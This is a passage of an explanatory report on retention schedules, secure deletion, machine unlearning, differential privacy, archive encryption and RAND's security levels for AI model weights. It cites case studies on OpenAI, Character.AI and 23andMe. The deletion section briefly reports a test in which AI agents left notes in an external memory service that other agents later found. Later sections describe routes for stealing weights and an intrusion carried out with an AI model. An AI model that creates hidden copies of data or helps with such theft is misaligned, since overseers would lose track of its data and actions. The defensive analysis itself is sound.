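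"Bulk" means more than 100 people for genomes and more than 10,000 for health or financial records. The definition, reproduced in ReadRegs' *Title 28 · DOJ*, adds together transactions over the preceding 12 months, so a company can't avoid the rule by selling a large dataset in small pieces. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or de-identified, which makes sense given the risk that someone will collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The rule closes some of the legal routes by which a copy could reach a foreign government, but it doesn't stop theft or require anyone to delete data.

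### Whether one holder's deletion makes a difference

Deleting a record achieves nothing if the likely attackers already have the same content, and one objection to deletion is that most data has already leaked. In the worked example, however, keeping the record for five years is the better choice only if the probability that they already have the content is at least about 74%. A probability that high may be realistic for a home address, but is much less so for last month's conversation with a chatbot.

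Earlier leaks can also make a new one more dangerous, as when attackers got into 23andMe accounts using reused passwords that had leaked from other sites. The objection therefore holds for exact duplicates but not for data that adds to what has already leaked.

Others argue that one holder deleting its data does little to reduce the risk if others keep the same data. Suppose ten organisations hold the same dataset for five years, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 64%. If one organisation deletes its copy at the start, the chance falls to about 60%. If that organisation were the only holder, deleting the copy would cut the chance from about 9.6% to zero.

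Deletion by one of ten holders is thus still worth about 40% as much as deletion by a sole holder. Before deciding, a holder should find out who else has the data. If many do, an agreement that all of them delete it, or move it to one well-protected archive, would achieve far more than any of them could alone. A company's own logs, source code and unreleased models may have no other holder, in which case the objection doesn't apply.

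### A schedule that responds to new capabilities

Most retention schedules rely on dates, but a new attack can appear the day after an annual review. Anthropic already links retention to capability for its own models. *Covered Models* describes how the company designates models that cross certain capability thresholds, which makes them subject to the 30-day retention minimum. The list had six models by November 2026. Anthropic keeps more data because its models could do more harm. A holder can use a similar trigger to keep less when other people's models become able to exploit its files.

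The periods below are starting points for a holder to adjust with the decision rule.

| Asset | Starting period | Event that triggers an early review | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text and uploaded files | 30 days, unless the user saves them | A test identifies more people, or infers more about them, than the holder's limit allows | Shorten the period or stop storing the riskiest fields |
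| Passwords and keys found in logs | Remove at once | None needed | Change them |
| Records of who opened what | One year | Intruders elsewhere stay hidden for longer | Lengthen the period |
| De-identified research data | Until others have had time to check the results | A new attack, or a large leak about the same people | Move it to a secure processing environment or delete it |
| Encrypted archives | As long as somebody needs the content | A credible warning about the encryption method | Delete what no longer matters and re-encrypt the rest |
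| Retired model weights | As long as research or a promise requires | A new method extracts private data | Delete them, or take them offline if a promise prevents deletion |
| Reports of unrepaired flaws | Until every important system has the repair | A model learns to exploit similar flaws | Speed up the repair and restrict access |
| Hazardous research data | Until the project ends | A widely available model can supply the missing step | Restrict access or delete it |

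The schedule should name a person to watch for these events for each asset and list the tests or announcements they follow. It should also set a deadline for the review, such as 14 days, and make deletion the default if nobody decides by then, unless the law requires the holder to keep the asset. Without a default, a review can drag on, as PHP's discussion of its memory problem did. An annual review is still necessary, because an intelligence agency or a criminal group may not announce a new capability.

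The trigger for a review should come before an attack becomes practical, because deletion takes time. The large AI providers allow up to 30 days to clear a chat from their systems. For personal data, a holder could begin the review once an attack can pick the right person from a shortlist, without waiting until it can find them on the open web.

When a trigger occurs, the holder repeats the calculation for the time that remains. Suppose the company in the example had put the chance of a capability at 10% and decided to keep the records for five years. Two years later, a test shows that an ordinary attacker could soon exploit the records, and the company raises its estimate to 90%. Keeping each record for the last three years would now cause about $21 of expected harm, up from about $2, for roughly $3 of benefit, so the company should delete the records three years early. This calculation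 excludes any copies stolen in the first two years.

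## Deleting data so that no usable copy remains

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes only the entry that shows where to find it. The contents stay on the disk until new data replaces them, and other copies may remain in backups, with suppliers and in anything the organisation has made from the file. Deletion is complete only when recovering the content from any of these places would take more effort than a likely attacker would spend.

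### The procedure

The order matters, because some steps destroy information that other steps need.

1. Map the copies. List every place that holds the data, including backups, test systems, laptops, search indexes and suppliers. AI agents can also create copies that nobody planned. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, describe a test in which OpenAI's agents left notes in an external memory service, where agents working on other tasks found them. Check for a legal hold at this point, and save a list of the identifiers of the records to delete, because the copies are harder to find once the main database is gone.

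2. Stop new copies. Switch off the exports and scheduled jobs that copy the data. Otherwise a nightly job can bring back records that staff erased that afternoon.

3. Erase primary storage, using a method that suits the device.

4. Let backups expire or destroy their keys. Backup software often packs thousands of records into one file, so removing a single record is difficult. If an organisation keeps each backup for 90 days, a record it erases on 1 March survives until 30 May. Anyone who restores a backup in April brings the record back, so staff should keep the list of identifiers until the last backup expires and repeat the deletion after every restore.

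5. Obtain confirmation from suppliers. Each supplier should state what it deleted, when and how, how long its own backups last, and which subcontractors had the data.

6. Deal with derived data, which means anything the organisation produced from the records, including AI models.

7. Keep proof. For each storage device, record the serial number, the method and tool, the result of the check, and who carried it out and when. The proof should identify records by a random number, since a list of deleted patients would itself be a medical record.

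### Overwriting and physical destruction

The usual reference for the third step is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). NIST published the current version, Revision 2, on 26 September 2025. It focuses on how an organisation should run its deletion programme and refers readers to other standards for most device-specific techniques.

In the July draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) sort methods by the effort an attacker would need to recover the data. Clearing a device prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging it prevents recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, and may leave the device usable. Destroying it also prevents recovery by a laboratory, but the device can no longer store data.

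Overwriting replaces the old data with meaningless data. Ordinary overwriting only clears a device. Some older procedures repeated it up to 39 times, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

Overwriting is unreliable on flash memory, which phones, memory sticks and most new laptops use. A flash drive spreads writes across its cells to wear them evenly, so new data may go into different cells and leave the old data intact. Drives also have spare capacity that the user can't see. In the draft's example, the user sees only 900 GB of a drive's 1,024 GB, so overwriting everything visible could leave old data in the other 124 GB. Many drives have a built-in command that reaches the hidden areas, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

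Physical destruction is the best choice for paper and for drives too broken to accept commands. Burning and melting work well, but the draft recommends shredding or crushing drives only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much data in a small area. A strong magnet can erase an older hard drive but not flash memory. Cloud customers can't use any of these methods because they never have the drive, so cryptographic erasure may be their only option.

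### The trap in cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. It takes a fraction of a second, however much data there is. If each customer's data has its own key, a company can erase one customer's data from a shared drive without affecting the others'. It can also work on copies the holder can't reach. If a thief has an encrypted backup but not the key, destroying the key means the thief can read the backup only by breaking the encryption.

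Destroying the encryption key leaves the encrypted data in place, so the erasure works only until someone breaks the cipher. No known attack threatens AES-256, but an archive encrypted with a little-studied cipher may become readable again. If the content will matter for decades, the holder should also overwrite or destroy the storage wherever possible.

A surviving key can expose the data much sooner. If a company destroys a key today but keeps nightly backups of its key store for a year, anyone who obtains yesterday's backup can still read the data. Other copies of the key may be in a recovery service, on an administrator's laptop or on the encrypted disk itself.

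Even an encrypted copy of the key is a risk if only RSA protects it. If the software derived the key from a password, anyone who guesses the password may be able to recreate the key after the holder has destroyed it.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if the device held sensitive data before it was encrypted, or if nobody knows whether it did. The unencrypted data may still be in hidden parts of the drive. According to NIST, the final version adds guidance on erasing keys and clarifies when organisations may rely on keys managed outside the device.

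### Summaries and embeddings

The EDPB's draft guidelines contain a useful test for derived data. Brännvall and colleagues explain it as comparing two versions of an output, one made with a person's records and one without. If somebody can learn something specific about the person only from the first version, the output depends on that person's data and should be deleted along with the records.

A written summary of one person's conversations nearly always has to be deleted along with them. If a support assistant notes that a customer is recovering from surgery and behind on rent, the note preserves the most sensitive part of the chat. A statistic about 10,000 customers can usually stay, but updating a small count after a deletion can reveal the deleted information. If a clinic's published number of patients with a condition falls from 12 to 11 just after one person asks for deletion, anyone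 who knows about the request can guess the diagnosis.

The holder must also delete embeddings, because they can reveal the text they came from. Some databases only mark a deleted embedding as inactive and leave its numbers in the file until the index is next rebuilt. The holder should rebuild the index from the remaining documents and then erase the old one.

Deletion is much easier if every summary and embedding is stored with the identifiers of the records it was made from. Without those identifiers, the safest course is to delete all the derived data and regenerate it from the remaining records.

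### Models trained on the deleted records

A chatbot's memory feature usually stores notes about the user outside the model, where the user can view and delete them. KC and colleagues contrast these notes with information that a model memorised in training, which has no separate entry in the weights that anyone could find and delete. Removing the influence of that information is called machine unlearning, and it can be exact or approximate.

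Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the deleted records. The new model can't have memorised records it wasn't trained on, though it may contain the same facts from other people's records. Retraining is also expensive, and for GPT-4 would have cost around $78 million each time.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose group contained it. With S equal groups and k deletion requests spread at random, the expected share of the training to repeat is

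1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

| Deletion requests, with 20 groups | Share of training to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Almost no time is saved once there are many deletion requests. Splitting the data into more groups restores the saving, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. Bourtoule and colleagues' method was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only about 1.4 times as fast on a large collection of images.

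Developers of large language models normally train one big model, so they can't easily use this method. They can leave the deleted records out of the next model and erase the old one when the new one is ready. A company that adapts somebody else's model can do better by keeping customer data out of the main weights and using it only to train a small add-on, which takes little compute to retrain.

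Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the records. A simple method runs training in reverse on those records, making the model less likely to produce their text, while ordinary training on other text protects its general ability. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for full retraining. The developer has to do enough unlearning to remove the information without making the model worse at everything else.

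It is hard to check whether approximate unlearning has worked. The proper comparison is with a model retrained without the records, but a developer who had one wouldn't need the approximation. Testers therefore ask the model about the deleted material, and a failure to answer shows only that those questions didn't draw it out. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after unlearning designed to preserve their general ability. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Fine-tuning can also bring back unlearned material.

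An auditor can't prove from a model's weights alone that a record wasn't used in training. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on different datasets can produce the same weights. The auditor has to use the developer's data lists and training logs to check how the developer trained the model.

Even exact unlearning can reveal what was deleted if the old model still exists. In 2021, Min Chen and colleagues found that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion can often work out whether a particular record was the one removed. The developer should therefore also delete old versions of the model and their checkpoints.

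### Losing the means to test for leakage

Deleting the source data also makes it harder to find out what a model has memorized. A common test, called membership inference, requires a copy of the training record because it compares how the model responds to that record with how it responds to similar records it was not trained on.

Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a model before release and finds no significant leakage. Someone whose data was in the training set then withdraws consent and asks the company to erase it. The earlier test averaged over many records, so it reveals little about this one person. Once the company has deleted the training data, it can't repeat the test.

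Shortly before deleting records, a developer can run the strongest available test of whether the model leaks them, and keep the scores. Keeping the records themselves for later tests would defeat the purpose of deleting them. The developer can also keep any invented records it planted in the training data, because they describe nobody, but these can't show whether the model memorised a particular person's record.

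### ChatGPT: a court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI had told users that it would delete chats from its systems within 30 days of a request, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and they wanted deleted chats kept as possible evidence.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In her order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order. She told it to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

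According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business customers who built on its models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news outlets. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve what it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October, OpenAI described this as limited data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. A chat that a user deleted in May and expected to be gone by June could therefore still have been stored at OpenAI in the autumn.

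The dispute then moved to chats in OpenAI's ordinary logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

The only sure protection was not to store the conversations. OpenAI might also have avoided the broad order by offering a separated or anonymised sample in January, since Wang had asked about one. The published promise included legal exceptions, but few users would have guessed that one lawsuit could suspend deletion for nearly everyone.

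### Character.AI: chats sold with the company

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, some of which posed as therapists. Its privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a therapist character assuring testers that anything they shared would stay private.

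Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its models, training data and users' chats up for sale. It argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A US Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

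In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract the company filed in November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Under the terms then proposed, the buyer could have ignored deletion requests and resold the data. The court has since ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

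On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, at just over $32 million. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the investment firm Octave Advisors is backing the bidder. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The transfer excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The court has yet to approve the sale and is due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

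Leaving out the minors' accounts is an improvement, but the adult accounts could still include children who gave a false age. The sale also includes the AI models, and the announcement doesn't mention whether the company trained any of them on minors' chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

Character.AI could have prevented most of this by deleting old chats on a schedule, so that a bankruptcy would have exposed a few months of conversations instead of years. It could also have stated plainly what would happen to the data if the company failed, with deletion as the default for anyone who didn't agree to a transfer. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December. Users can still delete their chats before then, but they can't check whether those chats remain in its backups and models.

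### 23andMe: genetic data sold to a non-profit

23andMe had told customers that they controlled their genetic data and could delete it at any time. Its privacy policy also allowed it to transfer the data in a bankruptcy or sale. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and over the next few months about 1.9 million people, roughly 15% of its customers, asked it to delete their data.

In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop 23andMe from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. Later that month, the court approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and continue honouring deletion requests. The sale closed in July.

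This was a much better outcome for customers than a sale to an unknown buyer, but it depended on who happened to bid. Deletion was also less complete than many people probably assumed. The company and its laboratories kept some genetic information, along with the customer's birth date and sex, to comply with laboratory rules. Customers couldn't withdraw their data from finished research, and deletion didn't affect the copies that thieves had taken in 2023.

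An opt-in rule would have prevented the transfer of most of the data. 23andMe could have asked each customer for consent before the sale and deleted the data of anyone who didn't agree. It could also have offered from the start to erase a customer's genetic data after delivering the report, and kept a separate, shorter record to satisfy the laboratory rules. Either change would have made the company less valuable, which is partly why such promises need to be binding before a company gets into trouble.

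### Signs that deletion is incomplete

An auditor can find many failures without seeing the deleted data. The most direct test is to create an invented customer, ask the organisation to delete it in the usual way, and search for it everywhere once the stated period is over. Other warning signs include:

- **Missing devices.** The organisation bought 500 drives, has 430 in use and holds certificates for 60. Certificates show that it erased particular drives, but they can't account for the other ten.
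- **The wrong method.** The certificates list ordinary overwriting for flash drives, or a magnet for any device with flash memory.
- **Surviving keys.** The organisation has a backup of its key store from before the date on which it destroyed the key, or it switched on encryption after the first data arrived.
- **Unexamined success messages.** In a sample statement in the July 2025 draft, a drive that finds a defect where it stores a key tries to rewrite that spot and can still report success. The auditor should ask the manufacturer what its drives do in that situation.
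- **Confirmations that come too early.** A supplier confirms complete deletion after 10 days but keeps its backups for 35.
- **Records that return.** A test restore brings deleted customers back, and nobody has a list for deleting them again.
- **Leftover derived data.** The search index has entries for documents that no longer exist, or a chatbot still uses a fact from a deleted conversation.
- **Models older than the deletion.** A model trained on the records is still in use, and the only evidence of unlearning is that it doesn't answer questions about them.
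- **A log without exceptions.** Deletion sometimes fails because of broken drives, legal holds or slow suppliers. If a large organisation has recorded no failures in several years, it probably isn't checking.

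## Protecting what has to be kept

After deleting what it can, an organisation has to protect the rest for as long as the contents matter. It has to guard against everyone likely to want a copy in that time, including people who have no use for one yet. Payment card data needs protection from today's criminals for about five years. The threats to a genome database include an intelligence agency that could steal the file this year and study it for the rest of the century, and better security in ten years' time would not undo that theft.

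The strongest measure is to store less data, because nobody can steal data that isn't there. Locks and encryption are weaker because somebody could get past them.

### Holding less

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may hold only the personal data that its purpose requires. A website that has to know whether a customer is an adult can store "yes" instead of a birth date. An organisation can look for fields it could drop by recording which fields staff and software read over a year.

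If a field has to be kept, a less precise value may be enough. Suppose a town has 30,000 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years. There are 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so about 60% of residents have a combination that no one else in town shares. If the holder stores only year of birth and sex, about 190 people share each combination. But adding one of 200 equally common occupations would reduce that number to about one, so the holder has to judge the fields together.

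Making values coarser doesn't help much with free text, because ordinary phrases identify people. A company can instead replace the transcript of a support call with choices from fixed lists, such as 12 products, 20 faults, and whether the call solved the problem. None of the 480 possible entries mentions the caller's illness, which a written summary might include.

The drawback is that nobody can later answer questions the lists weren't designed to cover. A company that kept only fault categories couldn't check whether its chatbot had given dangerous advice. It also couldn't tell whether the software had chosen the right categories, unless it kept a random sample of full transcripts for a few weeks and checked the categories against them.

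Minimisation usually fails because people gradually start storing the data again. For example, a programmer switches on detailed error logging that records whole conversations, or staff type diagnoses into a "notes" field. A made-up customer record, like the one used to test deletion, can show where this happens.

### Letting people query data without copying it

Some data has to stay detailed. A study of a rare disease may need exact dates and diagnoses, but the researchers don't need their own copy. Brännvall and colleagues describe a secure processing environment, in which researchers work on the data where it is stored. Each user has a defined role, and the operator logs what users do and sets how much computing power they have. Users can't bring in outside data without permission, which makes it harder to match records to names.

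Every output goes through an airlock, where a reviewer decides whether it may leave. An output that fails goes back for changes, such as merging small groups in a table. The reviewer can be less strict if the output is going to a known partner with similar controls. If the output will be public, the reviewer has to consider what anyone could do with it.

OpenSAFELY has worked in roughly this way with English family doctors' records since 2020. Researchers write their code using made-up data, software runs it on the real records, and trained staff check the results. Researchers must remove counts of seven or fewer and round the others to the nearest five. Under the EU's new health data law, public bodies will review each download from such environments so that only non-personal data leaves.

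Two outputs that are harmless separately can reveal a person's salary when combined. If 20 employees earn £41,000 on average, and the 19 who aren't the director earn £40,000 on average, the director earns £60,000. The reviewer therefore has to compare each output with earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate.

Trained models are the hardest outputs to review, because nobody can read billions of weights and see whether they contain a patient's record. Findata, the Finnish health data authority, asks applicants to complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and will use it. Brännvall and colleagues consider such documentation useful but note that it doesn't measure the risk, so the operator should also test the model with attacks before releasing it.

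A safer choice is to keep the model on the provider's own systems and let outsiders send it questions. If a new attack appears, the provider can tighten the limits, retrain the model or close the service. It can't do any of this once it has handed over the weights. But even after the service closes, people can try later attacks on the answers they have saved. Limits on the number of questions may also fail if somebody spreads the questions over many accounts, as the distillers did. Returning only a label, such as "high risk", gives an attacker less information than a precise score, though some attacks still succeed.

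This protection makes researchers wait for reviews, and they may be unable to use their usual software or add their own data. Anyone who wants to repeat their study needs access too. The operator has to pay for reviewers and computers.

An administrator who exports a file to fix a fault, or a user who photographs the screen, can bypass the protection without anyone noticing. Comparing the amount of data that left the network with the amount the airlock approved would reveal the export but not the photograph.

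### A guarantee against unknown attacks

A reviewer can test only for known attacks. Differential privacy also covers unknown ones, usually by adding random noise to results. A process M that turns data into a release is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. The number e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) means the person's data makes less difference to the result. The last term, δ (delta), allows a tiny chance that the limit doesn't hold, and it is zero in the simplest methods.

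Suppose a clinic has 12 patients with a certain condition and publishes the number with an ε of 0.5. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 2, so the clinic might publish 14 or 11. Any result is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely with a particular patient in the data as without. A neighbour who knows about all the other patients, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this person was counted, can become at most 62% sure. That limit holds whatever computer or outside data the neighbour gets later.

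If the clinic publishes a new count every month, the ε values add up and the protection weakens, because the neighbour can average the counts to cancel out much of the noise.

| Monthly counts published | Total ε | The neighbour's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

These are upper limits, and more careful accounting can give lower ones. To keep the simple total at 0.5 over ten months, the clinic would have to add noise averaging 20 to each count. That much noise would make a count of 12 useless but hardly affect a count of 12,000. The holder should therefore set a total ε for the life of the data and stop publishing once it is used up, even if later researchers have better questions.

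It also matters whether the guarantee covers each chat or all of a user's chats together. A company might promise an ε of 0.1 for each chat. For a user with 100 chats, the total could reach 10, which allows a result to be about 22,000 times as likely with that user's data as without it. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for ε, so a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy that protects very little.

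Even a small ε doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general. If a study finds that a job causes lung disease, an insurer can apply the finding to someone who never took part.

Training a language model with differential privacy still makes it much less useful. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained this way, and found it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee had an ε of 2, but it covered each passage of 1,024 tokens instead of each person, so somebody whose details appeared in many passages would get less protection.

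A programming mistake can remove the guarantee even though the software appears to work, for example if it adds noise to the totals but not to a chart. Auditors can plant invented records in the data and test whether an attack detects them more often than the guarantee allows. Brännvall and colleagues warn that a weak audit can miss a faulty program, so the audit needs the same validation as a re-identification test.

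### Encrypting archives for decades

Contracts and medical records that somebody must read exactly as written need encryption, because adding noise would alter them. The choice of encryption method depends on who has to read them.

An organisation that writes and reads its own archive doesn't need public-key encryption. It can encrypt the files with AES-256, encrypt the keys to those files with an AES-256 master key, and keep the master key in a separate hardware device. This avoids RSA and elliptic curves, the parts of an encryption system most likely to be broken.

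If other people send it data, it does need a public-key method, and a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method is the cautious choice. Each method produces a secret, and the software mixes the two to make the key that encrypts the data:

key = H(s₁, s₂)

H is a function whose output nobody can predict without knowing both secrets. The overhead is small. The usual version of ML-KEM has a public key of 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for X25519. A holder who worries about 256-bit curves can pair ML-KEM with a larger curve.

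Using separate keys limits the damage when one leaks. If a company uses a new key each month, a thief with one key can read only one month of a ten-year archive. But if the same RSA key encrypts all 120 monthly keys, breaking it exposes the whole archive. The company should also store the keys on a different server from the data, so that a thief who copies one server doesn't get both. The main new risk is losing the master key that protects the monthly keys, which would make the archive unreadable, so the company needs a backup of the master key under equally strict protection.

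To move an old archive to a new method, the holder can change the encryption on the keys or on everything:

- **Re-wrapping** means decrypting each file's key and encrypting it again with the new method. The files stay the same. At 1,000 keys per second, ten million keys would take under three hours.
- **Re-encryption** means decrypting every file and encrypting it again with a new key. A petabyte would take about 12 days at one gigabyte per second, and much longer from tape.

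Re-wrapping is enough if nobody could have copied the old encrypted keys. If somebody might have copied them, the holder should re-encrypt the files with new keys, because a thief who broke an old key could use it to decrypt any file stolen later.

Neither method affects files that have already been stolen. Suppose a thief copied an archive and its RSA-encrypted keys in 2025, and the owner re-encrypted everything in 2027. The thief's copy would still depend on RSA. Re-encryption would protect the archive only against later thefts, and only once the owner had deleted the old version from backups.

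The NSA's December 2026 advice on live systems starts with an inventory. The other steps Otto lists are updating the systems that issue certificates, dealing with equipment that can't take updates, and moving web connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the standard that protects them. Valsorda would begin with key agreement. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), from the security consultancy Latacora, suggests that anyone who found in 2024 that their software didn't support post-quantum key agreement should check again.

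Old equipment is the main expense. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet adopt the new standards, and warns that buyers who ignore them may face costly hardware replacement. A stopgap is reasonable for data that will soon stop mattering, but not for a medical archive. The new algorithms may need replacing too, so Hurst wants organisations to be able to change algorithms again without an outage.

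A migration can appear complete when it isn't. If one end of a connection doesn't support ML-KEM, the software usually falls back to an older method without notifying the user. The holder should log the method each connection used, because a setting shows only the preferred method.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

A developer can't make weights coarser, and it has to decrypt them to run the model. In 2024, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

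| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
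| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users; eight layers |

A state that made stealing one laboratory's model a top priority could still defeat SL4 security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require government help.

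Limiting how fast data can leave slows the theft of model weights because the weights are large. At 10 megabytes per second, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take nearly four months, but the connection could still carry about 25,000 tokens of text per second. Some experts thought such limits could be very effective without affecting normal work, while others thought they would fail and seriously disrupt it.

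The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit it to a few dozen at most, but others considered that unnecessary or impossible. Researchers who have to work through a restricted interface can't freely inspect or modify a model, so experiments take longer. At SL5, engineers couldn't plug in a device to repair an urgent fault. The experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2, so the evidence for the most demanding measures is weaker.

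Many of them supported confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and proves which software it is running before it receives the key. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys from current processors and could forge the proof. So a developer using this method still needs guards and has to trust whoever runs the data centre.

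The other ways in are often mundane. RAND lists 38, including bribery, spare copies with weaker protection and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Strong protection for the main copy doesn't help if an engineer has left another copy on a test server. The theft from LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

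A developer may not find out for a long time that someone has stolen its model weights. RAND notes that most skilled long-term intruders go undetected for years. To check its alarms, the developer can have an outside team try to steal a harmless file as large as the weights.

None of this protects training methods well. In a later study, RAND set out five similar levels for protecting them but found the methods much harder to contain than weights.

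### What the laboratories claim and what outsiders found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' 2025 policies, lists protecting model weights as a shared theme. Some companies' promises are more specific than others. Google DeepMind's policy recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability, from about SL2 to about SL4. Anthropic adopted stricter rules when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for sensitive access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

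Outside assessments suggest that security is still well short of SL4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading developers at roughly SL3.

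Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see many of the most important controls. But Faisal also cites Anthropic's own risk report from August, in which the company said its security was inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, as out of scope, and added that no leading developer meets that standard. The report is better evidence than the leaked ratings, because Anthropic can see its own systems and had little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

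Two incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in AI companies' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. In July, the small security firm Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* attributes the break-in to three researchers using Claude. Using a model or reading code isn't the same as copying the weights, which should be behind further defences, but a government could put far more than three people on the task.

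Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Without a requirement, a company that slows its research to reach SL4 risks falling behind competitors that don't.

### A model that needs more protection than its abilities suggest

Suppose a developer has just finished the base stage of training a new model. With current tools, it completes 20% of a set of difficult AI research tasks, the same as the best open-weight model. By that comparison, a thief would gain nothing from stealing the weights today, so SL2 might look sufficient.

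But the developer expects a year of further training and better agent software to raise the score to 70%, while open-weight models reach 40%. A thief who copies the file now could make the same improvements and gain most of that 30-point advantage. A criminal gang couldn't afford the training, but a state with its own AI companies could. The developer should therefore plan for a state's hackers from the day the file exists, which requires at least SL4.

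If SL4 takes two years to build and the developer starts only when the model's abilities become alarming, the weights will spend most of their dangerous period under weaker protection. RAND generally recommends completing one level before starting the next, but makes an exception for slow measures when a developer has to move up several levels within a few years. New data-centre hardware is one such measure. Until it is ready, the developer can keep fewer copies of the weights, restrict access to a small team or delay the training run.

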